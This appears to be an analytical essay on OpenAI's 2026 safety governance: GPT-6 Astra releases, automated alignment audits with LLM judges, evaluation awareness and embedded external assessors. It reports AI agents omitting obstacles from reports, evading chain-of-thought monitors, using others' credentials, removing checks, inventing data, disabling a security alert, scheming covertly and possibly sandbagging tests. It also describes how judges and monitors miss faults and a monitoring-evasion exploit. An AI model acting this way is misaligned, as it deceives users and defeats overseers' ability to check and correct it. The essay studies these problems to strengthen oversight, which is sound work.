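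eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers the original version of the Preparedness Framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI had already revised that version in April 2025. It was still using the framework in November 2026, when it rated its newest models by the same levels. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

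The newer document adds a three-tier category for loss of control, and its wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. A model reaches the middle tier if its impact broadly equals an expert's on long, complex tasks and it can "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors of its chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when told to. One reviewer might decide that "sometimes" falls short of "reliably", and another might decide that a few more attempts would answer the question. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement.

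### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI held back some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities at release. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, customers could use the model for defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but it blocked requests to create exploits. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers the advanced functions first, then extend defensive uses through Daybreak, its programme for approved security users.

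This splits the release decision in two, since the same model can be acceptable for the public with one set of refusals and for a few approved users with another. It works only as long as the refusals hold. Restricting access also does not stop a model from overstepping its instructions during permitted work.

OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for that second kind of fault. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's late-September explanation that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both are matters of alignment. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

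GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), together with a lighter model called GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports several results from the card. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, quotes others. This is how GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra:

| Area | Result | What OpenAI did |
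|---|---|---|
| Attacks using recent flaws in V8 and Chrome | Ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% | Made default refusals stricter and limited the most permissive version to a smaller approved group |
| Most alignment tests | Similar | |
| Reporting obstacles | Left out known obstacles more often | Began investigating the cause |
| Jailbreaks | Resisted them less well in early tests | Adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses |
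| Monitoring of the chain of thought | Better at evading it in some tests | Expanded its monitoring of the models |

OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter refusals limit some legitimate research into security flaws and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Refusal settings are easier to change than a model's learned behavior. OpenAI could partly correct the weaker jailbreak resistance before release, but it was still looking for the cause of the omitted obstacles when the model went on sale.

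Suppose the shop's agent fixes the export but can't run the tests because the test database is down. If its closing message mentions only the fix, the user will probably assume the tests passed. A similar omission was one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's decisions on the two models may still be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra also had trouble staying within its authorisation, while GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been much worse at reporting its work. The explanation Bloomberg quotes contains no figures, so outsiders can't tell how bad a fault has to be before OpenAI holds a model back.

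GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better still at evading monitors. Each release looked acceptable compared with the one before, so this may be a case of bio-creep. In September, OpenAI promised not to let monitoring degrade beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It didn't give a figure for the limit. OpenAI could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape by reading both a model's chain of thought and its actions, but Mowshowitz expects that chain-of-thought monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most.

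### A High rating for self-improvement

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public that it had rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help make AI systems better. GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of that level. OpenAI used five tests, which Mowshowitz lists:

- finding out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a small program that performs a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip
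- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improving an already trained language model at a given task, with a fixed budget of time and compute
- training a machine learning model on data from a competition, for comparison with reference solutions

He calls the gain on training a small language model a huge jump. He thinks the five tests don't give a great picture by themselves, but are good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff have seen while using the model. He also credits OpenAI for announcing the rating instead of avoiding it.

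Self-improvement may become dangerous well before a model's public release. A research agent could alter the code or results of an evaluation, produce bad training data, or mislead researchers about an experiment. OpenAI warns that such actions might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, yet compromise the safety measures for later models. For example, the agent might change the judge that scores the next model's rollouts, or the test used to decide whether to release that model.

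That makes an agent's failure to report obstacles more serious than it would be in an office assistant. If an agent runs a safety test on 400 tasks, sees 60 of them crash and reports only the average of the rest, the researchers may approve a model on incomplete evidence. This matters even if OpenAI doesn't suspect the agent of planning it.

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for models rated High, but requires them during development only for models rated Critical. Safeguards for a model rated High for self-improvement could therefore come too late. This gap made little difference for GPT-6.2 Astra, because it was also rated Critical for cybersecurity. Before extending the model's use among employees, OpenAI tested its behaviour, improved the isolation of the company's research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks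 and can stop them. Mowshowitz thinks these precautions have some value but wouldn't be enough when they mattered most. A future model could be rated High for self-improvement without being rated Critical for anything, and the framework as written would then require less.

### Legal duties and self-written rules

The law now requires some of this work but leaves much of the content to the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's framework under the Californian law and the public summary of its safety and security framework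 under the European code.

The document covers risks such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI won't deploy the model until further measures have reduced it enough. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, based on what it calls a holistic judgement of all the evidence. It hasn't developed tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and expects monitoring after release to work better there than testing before release.

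OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. It can replace a test when it finds a flaw, as it did with the protein test, and it can change a threshold that it has called preliminary. Each change may have good scientific reasons, but the company also has a financial interest in the outcome. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

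Some evidence also favors OpenAI. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while competing closely with Anthropic, rated its own models at levels that require it to restrict them, and published unflattering results about them. A company that only wanted its safety reviews to approve releases probably would not have done all of this. Still, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra shows only that OpenAI will sometimes hold a model back, and gives no assurance that it would do so again under more pressure. OpenAI could offer more assurance by publishing, before it tests a model, how often the model may leave out an obstacle or evade a monitor and still be released.

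## Whether judges can clear a model that was trained by judges

A limit on how often a model may leave out an obstacle is useful only if someone counts the omissions. Alignment tests can produce thousands of long transcripts, more than people can read, so developers often use a language model to count the omissions. A similar model may have supplied the rewards used to train the candidate.

### An automated audit, step by step

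Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated alignment audits, in October 2025. An audit uses three models. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls, the target is the candidate under test, and the judge scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the tool's documentation, explains how they fit together. For the online shop's coding agent, an audit might go like this:

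1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes the scenario in ordinary language. Here it tells the auditor to pose as the shop's manager, report the export bug, and find out whether the agent will claim to have run tests that it couldn't run.
2. The auditor sends the bug report. When the agent tries to run the tests, the auditor returns an invented error from the test database.
3. The agent responds, and the auditor chooses its next message, perhaps that a customer needs confirmation within five minutes.
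4. If the agent stays honest, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier turn and try a different kind of pressure.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it on several dimensions. The Decoder lists deception and flattery among them.

A program could check part of this case by searching the record for a test command. It would help much less with one of the documentation's examples, in which the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode and seeks support for destructive plans. Someone has to judge whether the target's replies were helpful or dangerously encouraging.

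Rolling back helps an audit find faults but makes it a poor measure of how common they are. If the agent lies in 10% of attempts, an auditor that makes five independent attempts has a 41% chance of seeing at least one lie.

OpenAI also has AI agents look for bad behaviour. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists these audits as one of OpenAI's three methods, along with fixed tests and monitoring during training and use. According to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, the audits found models using someone else's credentials to finish a task, removing a check that held up their work, and inventing replacement data without telling the user. The audits couldn't establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

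### From transcripts to a score

*Petri*, a set of notes on the tool, describes how Anthropic used Petri 2.0 to compare Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 acted as auditors on 362 seed scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored every transcript, and the final result was the average score across all transcripts and the three judges.

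Using judges from three developers limits the damage if one of them favours related models. But averaging their scores can hide a fault that only one judge notices. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, scores of 9, 1 and 1 average 3.7. Averaging over many scenarios hides even more. If a model behaves perfectly in 361 scenarios and terribly in one, its average is only 1.02. Someone deciding on a release should therefore see the worst scores as well as the average, and read the transcripts behind them.

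The usual check on a judge is to compare its scores with people's scores for the same transcripts, but people don't always agree with one another. NeuronFeed summarises a study of compliance failures in which trained raters had a Fleiss kappa of 0.074. This measure is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. If they would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.074 means they agreed about 54% of the time. No judge can agree closely with a group of raters who agree so little with one another.

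In the same study, a small model built for the purpose was better than a leading general model at recognising replies from conditions that encouraged the bad behaviour, but worse at recognising replies that actually showed it. So a judge's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers label replies by the condition they came from or by the behaviour they show.

People can give a judge a clearer standard by writing down what they noticed. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed critiques less accurately without a human critique for comparison. A judge in a release test usually has no human critique either, because nobody has read the transcript before the judge does.

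### The argument from shared blind spots

When judges score much of the evidence for a release, a pass is weaker evidence than their general accuracy suggests if they miss the same faults as the judges used in training and training has pushed the model's bad behaviour towards those faults.

The table shows how much less, for 1,000 candidates of which 100 are flawed. Neither gate rejects any sound candidates:

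| Gate | Flawed candidates passed | Sound candidates passed | Share of passed candidates that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of flawed candidates | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| Catches 20% of flawed candidates | 80 | 900 | 8.2% |

Before the test, 10% of the candidates were flawed. A pass from the weaker gate barely changes that figure.

A release judge can catch 90% of faults in general but only 20% of those that remain after training with another judge. For example, a model might have 1,000 equally common kinds of fault. The training judge detects 875 of them, and training removes those, leaving 125. The release judge detects 900 of the original 1,000. If its errors are independent of the training judge's, it should detect about 90% of the remaining 125. But if the 100 it misses are all among those 125, it detects only 25 of them, or 20%. Developers who had tested the release judge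 on all 1,000 kinds would still believe that it catches 90%.

The example is exaggerated, because real judges don't overlap so neatly and training doesn't remove every fault it punishes. Training may also have made flawed candidates rarer, so a model that passes could be safer than before, even though passing is weak evidence of that. Each part of the argument needs to be checked separately.

Judges score much of the alignment evidence. They score Petri's transcripts, and a monitor rated the replayed tasks that OpenAI used to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. Capability tests rely less on judges. For example, a program checks whether an attack on V8 has worked, so a judge's blind spots can't affect that score.

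The evidence that judges share errors is reasonably good but mostly indirect. Voting brings only small gains, which suggests that a single model repeats most of its mistakes. Different models can also make the same mistake. The empty openings that Zhao, Liu and colleagues studied fooled judges built on several well-known models, so a developer who trained with one of those judges and tested with another could have passed a model that solved no problems.

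Judges might also favour models that resemble them, which would make the problem worse. Anthropic could measure this with transcripts like those from the Mythos Preview audit, by comparing how each of the three judges scores Claude targets and other targets, and checking whether Claude Opus 4.6 favours Claude targets more than the other two judges do.

Evidence also suggests that judges' blind spots are only partial. The judge that Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld tested was highly effective at spotting clear cases of reward hacking, and a sensitive monitor that read GPT-6 Astra's whole record missed almost none of the planted sabotage. The material a judge can read seems to matter as much as the choice of judge model.

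The best evidence that training shifts a model's behaviour towards faults that judges miss comes from Liu and Wang's experiment. Their policy became worse at following instructions, but a second judge that was not used in training scored it higher, mostly for its style. Someone who used only the second judge as a release test would have approved the change. OpenAI saw a related effect when it penalised its agents for suspicious thoughts and they learned to hide their intent.

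But training against a judge can also improve behaviour that the judge never saw. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on alignment tests that OpenAI wrote after training finished, so some of what it learned carried over to new situations.

On balance, the argument justifies giving a pass less weight, but not ignoring it. A pass should count for much less when the release judge reads the same material as the training judge and looks for the same faults, but only slightly less when the release judge has evidence that the training judge lacked.

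### When the model recognises the test

A judge with no blind spots could score every transcript correctly and still approve a bad model, because the model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. When this problem, called evaluation awareness, occurs, the transcripts are accurate but don't represent how the model behaves outside tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it thinks the task is real and in 0.5% when it recognises a test:

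| Version | Tests it recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Newer | 90% | 0.95% | 5% |

The newer version looks more than three times as safe, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers also showed that awareness of being tested lowers scheming rates. Some of the thirtyfold drop may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognizing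 tests.

Later models have often shown awareness that they are being evaluated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its evaluators or refused to answer in about 13% of cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The tests and counting methods differ, so these numbers don't establish a trend. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of GPT-6 Astra's alignment results.

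GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card, but the card gives no rate. Mowshowitz adds that the earlier model was often aware without mentioning it. A judge can only count awareness that appears in the transcript, so a model that stops mentioning its suspicions would seem to have improved.

Awareness can also distort capability tests, if a model does worse than it could when it recognises a test of dangerous knowledge. On OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level. Of two outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model recognised the evaluation and underperformed, deliberately or not. That is possible, but tests of different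 skills can also disagree for reasons unrelated to awareness. Researchers could learn more by running the same questions in a form that doesn't look like a test.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to reduce the problem with more realistic scenarios, and adds 70 new ones. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a related tool in which the judge scores the target's awareness and the scenario's realism separately from the target's behaviour. Developers could set aside transcripts with high awareness scores, but this would leave in those where the target is aware but doesn't say so, and may remove the hardest scenarios. A judge may also consider a scenario realistic when the target doesn't.

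### Evidence that the training judge never had

The easiest remedy is to keep the release judge out of training. This stops the policy from learning to exploit weaknesses that only the release judge has, but the policy can still learn to exploit weaknesses that the training judge shares, as in the example with 125 remaining faults.

A release judge can also influence training without supplying any rewards. Suppose developers score 20 equally good checkpoints and release the best. If each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, the winner will score about 4 points too high on average. If the judge favours confident prose, the choice will also tend to favour the checkpoint that writes most confidently. Developers need a second test that wasn't used to make the choice, and they should run it only on the winner.

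Checks of real outcomes, such as a program that opens the exported spreadsheet, are less likely to share a judge's blind spots. But they find only the faults someone thought to check for, so they work best alongside monitoring of real use. OpenAI found an unexpected fault in its own internal use, one that would have been hard to write a test for. HeadTopics reports that a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert.

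Developers could also measure how well the gate works by training models to have known faults, mixing them in with ordinary candidates, and counting how many the gate catches. If it caught 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 68% to 99%. A test of this size would distinguish a gate that catches 90% of faulty models from one that catches 20%, at a reasonable cost, but only for faults that resemble the planted ones. To test whether the gate shares the training judge's blind spots, developers would have to plant faults that the training judge had missed.

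Human testers make different mistakes from language models. Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with a GPT-4o update before its release, and OpenAI later rolled it back. But people can read only a small sample of transcripts. If human preferences supplied the reward, a policy that has learned to impress the people who compared its answers will probably impress human testers too. Testers who run the code or look up the facts avoid much of this problem.

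Inspecting a model's internals can reveal what its words and actions don't. Anthropic found that representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Researchers then altered the model's internal activity to suppress these representations. According to Transformer, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement.

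That is unusually useful evidence, because it estimates how much of a good result depends on recognising the test. But researchers have to know which representations to suppress, and suppressing them may change other behaviour too. Anthropic also thinks the cause may be harmless, since a model that recognises a test may pay more attention to its ethical principles without trying to deceive anyone. Either way, a release test would overstate how well the model behaves in everyday use.

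Another developer's tests may catch faults that a company's own tests miss. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, an exercise OpenAI called the first of its kind. Such exchanges add new scenarios, but each company sees only the other's finished model, not the training that produced it.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An assessor who works inside the company can examine training as well. On 12 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

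| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run |
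| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, in terms that are still vague |

Three of these assessments bear directly on the shared-blind-spot argument. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether training avoided giving models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. METR can look for faults in the rollouts that produced the policy, whereas a release test examines only the resulting policy. Transluce will examine the tests themselves, which comes closest among these assessments to measuring what a release gate catches.

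The engagements are short. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December and says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on an agreement about its scope.

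Goodfire's work is the hardest to see as an assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust a release.

The terms of publication have become somewhat better during 2026:

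| Assessment | What the assessor could or can publish |
|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | A post that OpenAI had to review and approve |
| METR and Redwood Research's pilot, July and August | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI had redacted |
| Apollo Research, announced in November | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce, announced in November | A report on released models, with a statement if restrictions affected the conclusions |

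METR (2026) disclosed the first of these conditions at the top of its June post. The second assessment shows what evaluators with access can find. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two researchers, one from each organisation, found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. They also found a possible way for coding agents to bypass security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

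Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined. Transluce takes no payment and will list the access that OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public may therefore not learn about a fault in the next model until after its release.

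Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing an unfixed security hole would help attackers. The same delay is harder to justify for a finding about deception, which users might want to know about before they rely on the model.

The strongest objections come from three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and says the reasons given for the dismissals were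 a pretext. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders say that all three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that they were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, but employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about outside contacts may be less candid with an assessor.

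Korbak described Altman's promise as an "awkward overpromise" from which OpenAI was quietly retreating. He argues that auditors need employee-level access and that hiring them for a specific job won't achieve the purpose. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx points out that it is employees who tell assessors what they have missed.

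OpenAI answers that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme's work on assurance, says the access is deep and covers some of the company's most sensitive tools. In an announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

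These replies are a fair defence of a pilot, but the assessors' access still falls short of an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company has the final say on much of what assessors investigate. Screening assessors for conflicts of interest is sensible. Letting the company decide which records and employees they can reach is a more serious weakness, because faults are most likely to remain where nobody independent has looked.

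More access wouldn't remove the dependence on judges either. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An outside organisation that uses similar models to read similar transcripts may share the company's blind spots, even though it has no stake in the result. Its staff can compensate by choosing different evidence, rereading samples themselves and testing the models directly, but this takes more time than a short pilot allows.

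Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It should include information on how test results affect release decisions, which the first one leaves out. With that information, Transluce could check whether a bad result has ever changed what OpenAI released.
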